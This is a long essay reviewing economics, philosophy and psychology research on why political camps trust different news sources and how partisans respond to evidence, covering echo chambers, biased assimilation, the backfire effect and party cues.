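*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, by the economists Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), models a reader who has to work out which sources are accurate but never learns the true answers. In each period she faces a new question, such as how well masks work or how much fraud there was in an election. She forms a rough opinion from her own reasoning or experience and then sees a source's report. Over many questions she notices how closely the source agrees with her, and the more it agrees, the more she trusts it. She knows that her opinions are often wrong but is sure that they don't lean towards either party, when in fact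 they lean slightly towards one.

The model describes the reader and each source by two correlations. Accuracy is the correlation with the truth. Bias is the correlation with one party's line on each question, and neither party's line is closer to the truth on average. Take these figures as an example:

| | Accuracy | Bias towards her party | Agreement with her reasoning | Accuracy as she sees it |
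|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own reasoning | 0.10 | 0.07 | – | 0.10 |
| Neutral outlet | 0.90 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.90 |
| Partisan outlet | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.0965 | 0.965 |

The agreement between the reader and a source is

(her accuracy × the source's accuracy) + (her bias × the source's bias)

For the neutral outlet this is 0.10 × 0.90, or 0.090. For the partisan outlet it is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.07 × 0.95, or 0.0965. She knows that her reasoning correlates with the truth at only 0.10, so a perfect source would correlate with her reasoning at 0.10 too. She therefore divides each figure by 0.10 to estimate the outlet's accuracy. This gives 0.90 for the neutral outlet, which is correct, and 0.965 for the partisan outlet, whose real accuracy is 0.30.

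Suppose a man leans the other way by the same amount and follows an equally partisan outlet on his own side. His estimates and hers will correlate at about −0.81, so when one of them thinks a problem is serious, the other will usually think it minor. If both had followed the neutral outlet, they would have agreed on every question.

Gentzkow and his colleagues emphasise that small biases can have these effects, but the bias has to be large relative to the reader's own accuracy. This reader's bias of 0.07 is 70% as large as her accuracy. If her bias were 0.05, she would put the partisan outlet's accuracy at 0.775 and prefer the neutral one. If her bias stayed at 0.07 but her accuracy rose to 0.50, she would put the partisan outlet's accuracy at about 0.43. The danger is therefore greatest on subjects people know little about at first hand. This fits Gallup's finding that the partisan gap was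 wider on national crime than on crime in people's own area.

The model can also explain why beliefs cluster. Suppose the reader knows her party's line on each question. She notices that it tends to match her own reasoning, and since she thinks her reasoning is impartial, she concludes that her party is usually right. With the figures above, she would come to think that its line correlates with the truth at nearly 0.6, when the real correlation is zero. She would then expect her side to be right on each new subject. She would think the neutral outlet favoured the other party, and she would become somewhat overconfident in her own judgment.

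These results describe a reader who has compared an unlimited number of reports with her own opinions. After 1,000 reports from each outlet, chance would typically shift each measure of agreement by about 0.03, roughly five times the difference between the two outlets. A real reader's trust would probably depend for years on luck and on her initial beliefs about the outlets.

Gentzkow and his colleagues show that seeing every source need not help a reader. Suppose there are three outlets, one perfectly accurate and one on each side with an accuracy of 0.6 and a bias of 0.8. If two opponents have biases 40% as large as their accuracy, and each follows only the outlet they trust most, both will choose the accurate one and agree. If both see all three, each will lean towards the partisan outlet on their own side, and their disagreement will rise from 0 to 0.14 on a scale that runs to 1. If their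 biases are 70% as large as their accuracy, each would have chosen a partisan outlet, so seeing all three cuts their disagreement from 0.58 to 0.33. Seeing more outlets thus helps people who would otherwise follow partisan ones, but can harm people who would have chosen a good neutral one.

Competition can make outlets more biased. In the model, a monopolist with equal numbers of customers on each side earns the most by being neutral, but when many outlets compete, some earn more by matching the bias of one camp.

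The divergence in this model requires bias, because an unbiased reader eventually learns how accurate every source is. But bias would hardly affect a reader's beliefs if she already knew how accurate the sources were.

### Discounting people who disagree

People may use a simpler rule and distrust evidence from anyone whose opinion differs greatly from their own. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) studied what happens when everyone in a community of researchers does this.

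Their model works like a group of doctors who can prescribe a familiar pill, which succeeds half the time, or a new one, which is slightly better, though the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Doctors who think the new pill is probably better prescribe it, while the others stay with the old one and so learn nothing from their own patients. Every doctor sees everyone's results. But the further apart two doctors' opinions are, the less certain each is that the other's data are real, and beyond some distance they ignore each other's results entirely.

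Suppose the new pill succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time. One doctor is 60% sure that it is the better pill, and another is 20% sure. The first tries it on ten patients and seven recover, so his confidence rises to 88%. If the second doctor trusted his data fully, her confidence would rise from 20% to 56% and she would start prescribing the new pill herself. Now suppose instead that doctors ignore results from anyone whose confidence differs from theirs by more than 50 points, and discount other results in proportion to the difference. Her confidence then rises only to 27%. The gap has grown from 40 points to 61, so she will ignore everything he reports from now on.

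When nobody discounted anyone's evidence, every simulated community reached a consensus, usually the correct one. When people did, about 50% of simulations ended in stable polarization, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the wrong answer. These shares depend on the researchers' settings, and the researchers counted a community as polarized even if it had a single holdout. Stable polarization requires people to completely ignore those whose opinions are far from their own. If everyone keeps a little influence over everyone else, the community eventually agrees, although it may take two or three times as long.

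O'Connor and Weatherall distinguish this rule from confirmation bias because people apply it to the source of the evidence, whatever the evidence shows. The doctor who distrusts an opponent would discount his failures as well as his successes. However, the rule resembles counting the prior twice, since her doubts about the pill affect her conclusion once as her prior and again as her reason for doubting the data. O'Connor and Weatherall note that the rule can be made consistent with Bayes' rule if she believes that people who disagree with her are likely to misreport. So whether she is biased depends on whether she has good grounds for that belief.

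Their real-world example is Lyme disease. Some doctors and thousands of patients believe that the infection can persist for years and that long courses of antibiotics help. Most doctors disagree, citing randomised trials that found no benefit. Both sides want to relieve suffering and can read the same journals, but critics of the long treatment regard its supporters as quacks, and the supporters suspect the critics of serving industry.

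People are sometimes right to be suspicious of industry. In 1954 American tobacco companies set up a research committee that selectively published misleading results about smoking, and a community that trusted everyone equally would have been easy to deceive. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that people could distrust sources whose results persistently differ from most other sources' results, instead of sources whose opinions differ from their own. This protects people against a lone propagandist but not against a mistaken majority.

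### How distrust can create factions

Weatherall and O'Connor's later paper, *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), gives each person in the model two unrelated questions to settle, such as whether vaccines are safe and whether genetically modified crops are safe. People now judge each other by how far apart their beliefs are on both questions together.

Suppose two people differ by 0.8 in their confidence that the crops are safe, where 1 would be complete opposition, and that people ignore anyone whose beliefs are more than 1 unit from their own. If the two agree about vaccines, the distance between them is 0.8, and they still learn a little from each other about crops. If they also differ by 0.8 about vaccines, the distance is about 1.13, and they learn nothing from each other about either subject. People who agree about vaccines therefore end up listening to the same evidence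 about crops, and their beliefs about crops move together.

In the simulations, beliefs on the two questions correlated more than they would have if people had judged each other on each question separately. This happened whether people formed both opinions at once or began divided over one of them. The effect was generally weaker with three questions. With very strong distrust, people sometimes split into four small factions, one for each combination of beliefs.

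The people in Weatherall and O'Connor's model share no ideology, and only trust connects their beliefs about vaccines to their beliefs about crops. The model therefore offers an explanation of why errors line up by party, which theories of general bias struggle to explain. Experimental evidence supports its main assumption, since people were less inclined to trust someone with a good record on an academic task if they thought that person's politics differed from their own. But the result depends on assuming that every disagreement adds to distrust. If people judged each other by the subject on which they agreed most, adding subjects could bring them closer together.

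Weatherall and O'Connor point out that the initial division could be by party or race rather than belief, provided that people distrust evidence from the other group. Chance then determines which group ends up with which belief. The model can therefore explain why one camp is sceptical of both vaccines and climate science, but not why that camp is the Republicans.

### Missing voices and discredited voices

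Nguyen distinguishes two situations that commentators often confuse. People in an epistemic bubble do not hear some relevant voices, perhaps only because they get their news from friends who resemble them. People in an echo chamber hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. Someone in a bubble can escape by seeing the missing evidence, but in an echo chamber the same evidence may have no effect or may strengthen the belief.

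Nguyen's account builds on research by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella into the American conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh, whose consistent attacks on the mainstream media gave his followers a reason to reject almost any source except him and his allies. Nguyen thinks echo chambers also form around liberal activism, diets and exercise programmes, although he doubts that those on the left have had as much political force.

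Leaders of echo chambers often protect their followers' beliefs by predicting criticism. If a leader tells his followers that the newspapers will deny his claims, they expect the denial, and it gives them no reason to change their minds. Nguyen adds that the fulfilled prediction gives them some reason to trust the leader more. This is doubtful, because the newspapers would also deny the claims if they were false, so the denial is almost no evidence of the leader's honesty. Followers can discount predicted criticism without making a mistake, but they are probably making one if it strengthens their belief.

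Pizzagate was a conspiracy theory about a child-trafficking ring run from a Washington pizzeria. In 2016 a believer named Edgar Welch entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered. Members of his online forum concluded that he was an actor the conspirators had hired.

Nguyen argues that people in an echo chamber may still be reasoning almost as they should. An opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to think that most of the people and institutions around him were corrupt and trying to mislead him. People in an echo chamber distrust others in the same way, and it is hard to tell from the inside which situation one is in.

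Several researchers have found that most people see news from across the political spectrum, and some concluded that fears about echo chambers are exaggerated. Nguyen replies that such findings are evidence only against bubbles, not echo chambers, since a person can read newspapers from the other side every day and believe none of them.

### Levy's case for reasonable deference

The philosopher Neil Levy (2022), in *Bad Beliefs*, goes further than Nguyen in defending the believers. He calls a belief bad if it conflicts with the view of recognised experts even though the evidence or the experts' opinion is widely available. His examples include climate change denial and vaccine rejection. He began writing a book that blamed such beliefs on irrationality, but now thinks that people usually arrive at them by responding sensibly to evidence.

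Levy compares people who hold false beliefs to a tourist whose map pranksters have altered. The tourist gets lost despite reasoning correctly from the information he had. Most evidence about public questions is what Levy calls higher-order evidence, which concerns which sources are reliable and what other people think. People give more weight to claims that several sources support and to speakers who seem expert or seem to share their values. Someone who rejects vaccines uses the same cues as someone who accepts them, but the cues have led her to unreliable sources. Levy concludes that teaching people to think critically will help less than improving the information environment, for example by making it harder for people without expertise to look like experts.

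Levy's comparison with the map fits vaccine rejection poorly, because the tourist has no reason to suspect his map, whereas someone who rejects vaccines has usually heard that most doctors disagree with her. She is reasonable only if she has good grounds for preferring other sources. Shared values provide some grounds, since a speaker who shares her values has less reason to deceive her, but they don't make him more knowledgeable about vaccines. People may also absorb the opinions of those around them automatically, in which case deference would be neither rational nor irrational. Levy does show that a false belief is poor evidence of bad reasoning unless one knows what its holder had reason to trust.

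### Elite cues

Party leaders are among the sources that people trust because of their values. This trust gives influence to elite cues, the signals that leaders send about what their side believes. A voter who hears a senator from her party say that crime is out of control may reasonably take this as a summary by someone who has looked into it.

Elite cues can explain several things that theories of general bias cannot. A leader speaks to millions at once, so the cue pushes them all in the same direction, whereas their individual mistakes would tend to cancel out. Leaders take positions on many subjects, so their followers' beliefs on unrelated subjects cluster. A party also has reasons to say that the country is in trouble when its opponents govern, and it stops saying so when it takes office. This would help to explain why the partisan gap over crime reversed between 2024 and 2026. People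 who follow politics closely hear more cues, which may be why factual gaps are wider among the politically interested, as Rekker and Harteveld found in the Netherlands.

Repetition strengthens a cue. Suppose a voter starts at even odds on a claim, and a leader's endorsement doubles them to 2 to 1, so she is 67% sure. Four friends then repeat what the leader said. If they have no other evidence, she should still be 67% sure. If she mistakes all five people for independent witnesses and doubles the odds for each, they reach 32 to 1 and she is 97% sure. Nguyen compares this mistake to buying more copies of the same newspaper to confirm a headline. He allows that repetition is evidence when the people repeating a claim have chosen their source well, as when scientists in other fields accept what climate scientists say.

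However, a match between leaders' and voters' beliefs does not prove that the leaders shaped the voters' beliefs. Voters may choose leaders who already agree with them, and politicians may follow opinion polls. Experiments that vary the source of a message can separate these possibilities.

### Whom Americans trust

*Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) reports that a third of Americans told Gallup in September 2026 that they had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media, including 50% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans. Democrats' trust has fallen from 76% in 2018, and *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026) attributes the slight overall rise since 2025 mainly to a sharp increase among Republicans.

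The size of the partisan gap varies a good deal from one outlet to another. Ad Fontes Media (2025), a company that rates news sources for bias, reproduced these figures from a Pew survey of 30 outlets:

| Outlet | Democrats who trust it | Republicans who trust it |
|---|---|---|
| BBC News | 52% | 20% |
| The New York Times | 49% | 16% |
| Associated Press | 47% | 16% |
| The Wall Street Journal | 37% | 21% |
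| The Daily Wire | 3% | 14% |
| Breitbart | 1% | 10% |

These figures only partly fit Gentzkow and his colleagues' model, in which each camp comes to trust its own partisan outlets. Democrats tend to trust most of the 30 outlets, while Republicans tend to be more distrustful. Few Republicans trust even Breitbart, a strongly conservative site, though many may not know it well enough to have an opinion. Fox News fits the model better, since 75% of conservative Republicans trusted it in 2020 and 77% of liberal Democrats distrusted it. Republicans' greater distrust could arise because most large outlets lean left, or because conservative leaders and broadcasters have taught their audience to think so, and figures on trust are not enough to separate these explanations.

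Trust in scientists differs less by party. In January 2026 the Pew Research Center reported that 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in them. The gap has been about the same since 2021, and Republicans' confidence remains far below its level at the start of the pandemic. Since most Republicans still express confidence in scientists, general distrust of science cannot be the whole reason for partisan disagreement over the climate or vaccines. People may trust scientists in general but distrust them on the few subjects that politicians fight over.

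### Where the first differences in trust come from

If people disagree about facts because they trust different sources, the next question is why they trust different ones. Their reasons often come from other sources, and their trust in those needs explaining too. Gentzkow and his colleagues prove that a reader who takes nothing on faith can never learn whom to trust, because she has nothing to compare a source with. She has to start by trusting something, which could be her own reasoning, her mother, the Bible or scientists.

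Small biases in people's reasoning may be enough to produce separate realities, because trust magnifies them. The Benton Institute's *Biased News Media or Biased Readers* describes an experiment in which the readers who most distrusted the news media also tended to be the most biased, though the distrust could have caused the bias. A flaw that everyone shares does not explain why one person leans left and another right. Gentzkow and his colleagues do not model where the bias comes from, but in several of their examples it comes from people's lives. A woman who went to good public schools may find it easier to think of the benefits of teachers' unions than of their drawbacks. Anyone might make her mistake of treating personal experience as typical, but the direction of the mistake depends on the school.

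Identity is another possible explanation. People belong to families, churches and parties before they have opinions about vaccines, and Weatherall and O'Connor's model shows how factual divisions can form along the same lines if people trust their own group more. Identity cannot explain which beliefs each group adopts. In the model this is a matter of chance, but in real parties leaders probably determine much of it.

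Values could similarly affect whom people trust, because people use them to judge who is on their side. They may also explain some of what looks like distrust of scientists. Pew's question is about confidence that scientists will act in the public's best interests, which concerns their motives as much as their knowledge. Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024) reports that Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to want scientists to play an active part in policy. Some Republicans who express little confidence may accept what scientists find but object to their political influence. But values change slowly, so they don't explain well why Democrats' trust in the media fell by 26 points in eight years.

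Institutions may also have earned distrust by their conduct. Americans' average confidence in their national institutions has been below 30% for five years (Saad 2026, *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*). *The surprising truth about trust in science* describes research that treats the falling confidence in American science as part of a wider loss of trust in civic institutions. But a general decline does not explain why the parties differ. Institutions' mistakes could explain that only if they harmed one camp more or if one camp heard more about them. Republicans' confidence in scientists fell during the pandemic, when scientists were advising on unpopular restrictions and politicians were attacking the advice, so the timing does not show whether the advice or the attacks caused the fall.

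The last explanation is that someone discredits the sources on purpose. Nguyen thinks that echo chambers are probably deliberate in most cases, because they help people gain and keep power. The evidence that such attacks work quickly is weak. The Daily Climate's *Public trust in science faces political challenges* summarises research suggesting that attacks on science during Trump's first term did not significantly reduce public trust, and that confidence rose in some groups. Attacks may take many years to work, or may need a crisis such as a pandemic.

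Someone who wants to discredit a source needs an audience that already trusts him. Limbaugh could turn his listeners against the newspapers only because they believed him, and according to Levy they did so partly because he seemed to share their values. Deliberate discrediting can therefore greatly widen differences in trust, but it is more likely to exploit existing differences in identity and values than to create them.

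## How people respond to evidence: controlled experiments

Experiments let researchers give both political camps the same evidence and measure how much each changes its beliefs. This helps them tell whether the camps disagree because they have seen different evidence or because they respond differently to the same evidence, which surveys cannot show. For decades, many psychologists and political scientists thought these experiments had found serious bias.

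### The capital punishment experiment

That view owes much to Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), which examined how people with strong opinions on the death penalty judge research about it. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm and consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two studies the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding the opposite.

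The students first saw a card with a study's result and rated how much it had changed their views. They then read how the study worked and what its critics said, rated its quality, and again rated how much their views had changed. All the scales ran from −8 to 8.

| Average rating | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How convincing the study finding deterrence was | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing the study finding the opposite was | −1.8 | 0.1 |
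| Own change in support for the death penalty, after both studies | +1.5 | −1.7 |
| Own change in belief that it deters, after both studies | +1.4 | −1.8 |

Each group found the study that supported its view more convincing, a tendency psychologists call biased assimilation, and each reported ending up with more extreme views. The researchers warned that social science would often "fuel rather than calm the fires of debate".

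When students had seen only a study's result, however, both groups reported moving in its direction. The study finding deterrence raised supporters' belief in deterrence by 1.9 points and opponents' by 0.7, while the other study lowered supporters' belief by 0.9 and opponents' by 1.6. After reading the methods and criticisms, but not before, students said that even a contrary study had moved them towards their own side.

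The experiment also had two serious weaknesses. It asked students how much their opinions had changed instead of comparing their opinions before and after they saw the evidence. A student who has just spent an hour defending the death penalty may say that she supports it more when she means that she supports it strongly. Every student saw evidence on both sides, so there was no comparison group to show the effect of either study.

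### Measuring the change directly

Later researchers found that whether they see polarization depends on how they measure change. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation, along with polarization in the changes that people reported in their views on capital punishment. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, a paper on violent video games, recounts that researchers who measured actual change did not find polarization, and that if anything opinions moved slightly closer together. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that some people become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but not many.

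Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the 1979 experiment online with nearly 700 people. They added a comparison the original lacked by randomly assigning people to read two studies that supported deterrence, two that contradicted it, two inconclusive ones, or a mixture.

Among people who read one study on each side, Guess and Coppock reproduced the earlier results. Supporters of the death penalty rated the favourable study 4.1 points more convincing than the unfavourable one, opponents preferred the unfavourable one by 2.2 points, and both groups reported becoming more extreme. But when Guess and Coppock compared the opinions of people who had read different evidence, they found that opinions had moved towards the evidence people read. On a seven-point scale, people who read two studies supporting deterrence believed in it about one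 point more than people who read two contradicting it. The difference was almost the same for supporters and opponents.

They ran similar experiments on the minimum wage, using videos, and on gun control, using graphs from an invented article. The table gives their estimates of how evidence for or against each claim or policy shifted people's views, compared with mixed evidence or, for gun control, no evidence.

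| Outcome | Opponents: evidence for | Opponents: evidence against | Supporters: evidence for | Supporters: evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the death penalty deters (7-point scale) | +0.62 | −0.40 | +0.24 | −0.72 |
| Preferred minimum wage | +$0.60 | −$0.70 | +$1.40 | −$1.70 |
| Support for stricter gun laws (percentage points) | +2 | −3 | +1 | −7 |

On gun control, only the last figure is clearly distinguishable from zero. Guess and Coppock surveyed people within weeks of the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, when opinions may have been unusually hard to move. Still, the evidence had the largest effect on people whose views it contradicted. Across all outcomes, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the evidence. In the two experiments with a follow-up, the effects were weaker after ten days but still present.

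Some individuals may have moved the wrong way even if the average did not, and Guess and Coppock do not claim otherwise. They also estimated each participant's response from characteristics such as party and strength of opinion. The estimated response was in the expected direction for 93% of participants when the evidence favoured a policy or claim, and for 77% when it was against. The later *Errata* reports that repeating the calculation for favourable evidence gave at least 97.7%. The experiment does not rule out occasional backlash, but it is strong evidence that mixed evidence does not usually polarize people.

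### Parallel updating

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) argues from these and many other experiments that arguments and facts move people in opposing groups in the same direction and by about the same amount. The effects are small, typically about five percentage points for an opinion article or a video, and between a third and a half of the effect remains after ten days.

One of his examples is a *Wall Street Journal* article in which Rand Paul, a Republican senator, argued for a flat tax. Coppock and two colleagues asked some people to read it and compared their support for a flat tax, on a seven-point scale, with that of people who had not read it. Among online workers, the article raised support by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Among journalists, lawyers and others with connections to policymaking, it raised support by 0.52 points for Republicans and 0.29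 for Democrats.

No group moved backwards on average, but the movement in the first result was only loosely "parallel". Republicans moved twice as far as Democrats, a difference too large to attribute comfortably to chance, so reading the same article widened the gap between them by more than half a point. Among the professionals, the difference was small enough to be chance. Coppock accepts that groups often differ in how far they move, but claims more firmly that they do not move in opposite directions.

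Parallel updating also leaves opponents as far apart as before. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), the political scientist Diana Mutz asked why the theory of parallel updating should give anyone hope of consensus. Andrew Little suggested that motivated reasoning might weaken the effect of unwelcome evidence without reversing it, which would explain why people do not converge. Jamie Druckman added that Coppock had neither measured nor changed anyone's motives. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that shared evidence polarizes people than against motivated reasoning.

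Coppock thinks the gaps between groups come mainly from group cues, which are signals of which side supports what, and from differences in the information each group receives. If he is right, differences in how opponents process an argument explain little of their disagreement.

### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

A study of corrections to false claims caused a similar scare. In 2005 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave 130 students a mock news story in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq. Some versions added that investigators had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read this correction agreed that Iraq had had such weapons just before the invasion, compared with 32% of those who did not. Among everyone else, the correction reduced agreement from 22% to 13%.

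Only 33 of the students were conservatives, and the effect did not reappear when Nyhan and Reifler ran a modified version of the experiment in 2006. *Processing political misinformation* recounts their explanation that conservatives had come to care less about the war. The same paper reports two experiments in which corrections reduced people's belief in false claims made by Donald Trump.

Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, ran a much larger test, with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues on which they expected backfire if it existed. They told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that the first 36 issues had produced one case, again on Iraq's weapons. After testing all 52, they reported finding no correction capable of causing backfire. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved the beliefs of liberals on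 85% of issues, of moderates on 96% and of conservatives on 83%. People still showed bias in how much they changed their beliefs, as they were especially willing to accept a correction that embarrassed the other side.

Nyhan has since revised his own conclusion. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he argues that corrections usually work a little, but their effects then fade or are outweighed by steady contrary messages from party leaders and friendly media. Americans became more likely to believe that Barack Obama was born in the United States after he released his full birth certificate in April 2011, but by 2012 belief had fallen back to its earlier level.

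People can also accept a correction without changing the opinion that rested on the mistake. *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* describes a demanding test in which researchers showed fact-checks of pro-Kremlin claims to people in Russia and elsewhere during the war. The fact-checks made beliefs more accurate but did not change views about the war. Evidence may therefore narrow disagreement about facts without narrowing disagreement about policy, since the two can have different causes.

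### Why a harsh rating does not prove a motive

Biased assimilation has held up in every replication. *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026) describes it as well established in how people judge both experts and their findings. But people can judge a study harshly when it contradicts their beliefs without wanting it to be wrong.

Suppose that half of all studies are sound and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half are no more accurate than a coin toss. A woman is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, and a man is 20% sure. Both read that a study has found deterrence. She expected a sound study to find this 74% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time, so she now thinks there is a 60% chance that the study is sound. He expected a sound study to find it only 26% of the time, so he thinks the chance is 34%. They applied the same rule but disagree about the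 study's quality because they started with different beliefs about deterrence.

Both of them still learn from it. The result is 7/3 times as probable if the death penalty deters as it is if it does not, so her confidence rises from 80% to 90% and his from 20% to 37%. If an equally credible study then finds the opposite, they return to 80% and 20%. They show biased assimilation and parallel updating at once, which is roughly what Guess and Coppock observed. Two decades earlier, in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (1999), Gerber and Green had used a model that allowed for both Bayesian and biased learning to make the general point that people can think poorly of a piece of evidence and still be moved by it.

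Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand criticised a body of research on politically motivated reasoning in their 2020 article *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. In the usual experiment, researchers randomly decide whether people see a finding that suits their party. But partisans' wishes and beliefs usually agree, so an unwelcome finding is usually surprising as well, and randomising the finding does not separate the effects of unwelcomeness and surprise.

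Starting beliefs can even account for polarization. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that the 1979 result is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence. Jern and colleagues make the same argument using networks of background beliefs. *What people learn from punishment* reports experiments in which researchers gave people different starting beliefs about an authority and then showed them how it punished someone. When the authority harshly punished an act that was only somewhat wrong, people with different views of the authority still disagreed about its motives. In simulations of four more such punishments, the disagreement lasted or grew.

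The economist Michael Thaler designed the experiment in *The Fake News Effect* (2024) to separate the influence of people's wishes from that of their expectations. He asked Americans factual questions about topics such as crime, immigration and climate change. For each question, participants gave the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying the true answer was higher, or lower, than their number. The message came from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied, and they had to judge which.

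Suppose a woman says that a crime figure is equally likely to be above or below 50. The experimenters therefore choose 50 as the number to use in the message, and a source tells her that the figure is higher. She thinks there is an even chance that the source is truthful. A truthful source would say "higher" if the figure were above 50, and a lying source would say it if the figure were below 50. She considers these equally likely, so the message gives her no information about whether the source is truthful, and by Bayes' rule she should still think there is an even chance that it is. If she trusts the message more when it suits her party, her prior beliefs cannot be the reason.

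Thaler found that people trusted messages favorable to their party more, by about nine percentage points. This is some of the clearest evidence that political wishes affect judgment. It depends on people giving their true midpoint as their first answer, because someone who shaded that answer against her party would have good reason to believe a message that favored it. A nine-point difference in trust would add up over many news stories, but it still leaves people open to much unwelcome news.

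### Are better reasoners more partisan?

Dan Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition predicts that skilled reasoners will be more polarized. In 2012 Kahan and colleagues reported that Americans with more scientific knowledge and mathematical skill were more divided over the risks of climate change. This was only a correlation, so they then ran the experiment on handgun bans that Van Bavel and Pereira describe. They published it in 2017 as *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*.

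About 1,100 people had to interpret a small table of results. In one version, the table showed how patients responded to a skin cream. Of those who used the cream, 223 improved and 75 got worse, and of those who did not, 107 improved and 21 got worse. The cream did not work, since 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but many people conclude that it did because 223 is the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public.

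On the gun ban question, people with weak mathematical skills were 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. Among people with strong skills, the difference was 45 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled partisans did the arithmetic only when the tempting wrong answer conflicted with their politics.

The result became one of the most cited in the field, but it has not held up well. In 2021 Emil Persson and colleagues published a large preregistered replication, meaning they had fixed their analysis before seeing the data. They too found that people did better when the answer suited their ideology, but in general this tendency did not grow with numerical skill. It did so only at the very highest levels of skill, which the theory does not predict. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand tested a large random sample of Americans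 and published the result as *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand also examined the effect of reasoning skill. In three studies, they measured people's factual beliefs in advance so that they could estimate the effects of party and prior belief separately. Party affected how people judged evidence even when prior beliefs were the same, which agrees with Thaler's result. Better reasoners were fairly consistently more affected by their prior beliefs, but they were not more affected by party.

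People who reason well should check whether a new claim fits what they know, so this pattern does not require a wish to protect their standing. Such checking may also explain why surveys find wider factual gaps among educated and politically interested people, who hold more beliefs about politics and connect them more closely. The original experiment provided some of the best evidence that partisan errors come from people using their intelligence to defend their side. Without that evidence, the information and party cues that well-informed people have absorbed explain the wider gaps among them just as easily.

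### Party cues against arguments

Coppock's theory leaves out messages that mainly tell people where a party stands, which he notes can push people apart. When Americans learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, Republicans usually become more favourable to it and Democrats less so. The political scientist John Sides, one of his critics, asked how much of politics consists of arguments that come without such cues.

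Experiments that give people both party cues and policy information suggest that the cues are powerful but do not keep people from responding to arguments. John Bullock reported in 2011 that when people received a reasonable amount of information about a policy, the information influenced them at least as much as their party's position did, and the party cues did not stop them from thinking about the policy. Earlier experiments in which party positions had far more influence than policy content had given participants little information about the policy.

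Tappin, Adam Berinsky and Rand tested the question on a larger scale in 2023, with 24 policy issues, 48 messages containing arguments and evidence, and 4,531 American partisans. Some people read a message, some learned that their party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position to the message, and some received both. The leader's position often moved people more than the argument did, but the argument had about the same effect whether or not people had heard that their leader opposed it. People seemed to add the two together as separate pieces of information.

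A leader's opposition did not weaken the argument, though it should have if partisans were protecting an identity by rejecting whatever threatened it. They behaved more like people who consider a trusted source along with everything else. The experiment concerned policies more than facts, and people heard from their leader once, not every day for years. A voter who constantly hears her party's position and rarely hears its opponents' arguments could end up with very different views than if she had heard each once.

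### Bias on the left and the right

The meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues found almost equal partisan bias among liberals and conservatives. The correlation between whether information suited people's politics and how favourably they rated it was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives. A correlation of about 0.25 is equivalent to a difference of half a standard deviation, so the average person who saw agreeable information rated it more favourably than about 69% of those who saw the disagreeable version.

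In a 2019 reply, *False Equivalence*, Jonathan Baron and John Jost argued that many of the experiments do not show bias, because it can be reasonable to doubt a study that contradicts what a person has good reason to believe. They also pointed to research outside the meta-analysis in which conservatives scored higher on dogmatism and lower on tests of reflective thinking, and were more likely to spread misinformation.

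The objection about prior beliefs is sound, and it applies to conservatives' ratings as much as to liberals'. Because of it, the experiments can show only that the two sides treat agreeable and disagreeable information similarly, not that they are equally irrational. The other objection concerns a different behaviour, sharing false news, which depends on what false news is circulating and on whom people trust. The two sides could therefore share it at different rates even if their judgment is equally biased. Wood and Porter's results for corrections, 85% of issues for liberals and 83% for conservatives, also suggest that the sides respond alike. On balance, unequal bias seems a poor explanation for why one camp holds a particular false belief.

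### The prophecy that failed

Accounts of trapped priors often cite an older study of people whose beliefs seemed immune to evidence. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, predicted that a flood would destroy much of the world on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter had observers join the group. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that when no flood came, the most committed members grew surer of their beliefs and began to seek converts. Coppock quotes the book's opening as a forceful statement of the idea that disproof can strengthen belief.

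Even if the account were accurate, it would be weak evidence about ordinary voters, because it concerned one tiny group, with no comparison group, and some of its apparent members were researchers. In 2025 Thomas Kelly's article *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* challenged the account using newly unsealed archives. He found that the group had been seeking converts well before the prophecy failed, and that afterwards Martin recanted, the group broke up and recruiting stopped. According to Kelly, the researchers knew that their central claims were false. He also found that they had interfered with the group, in part by inventing psychic messages.

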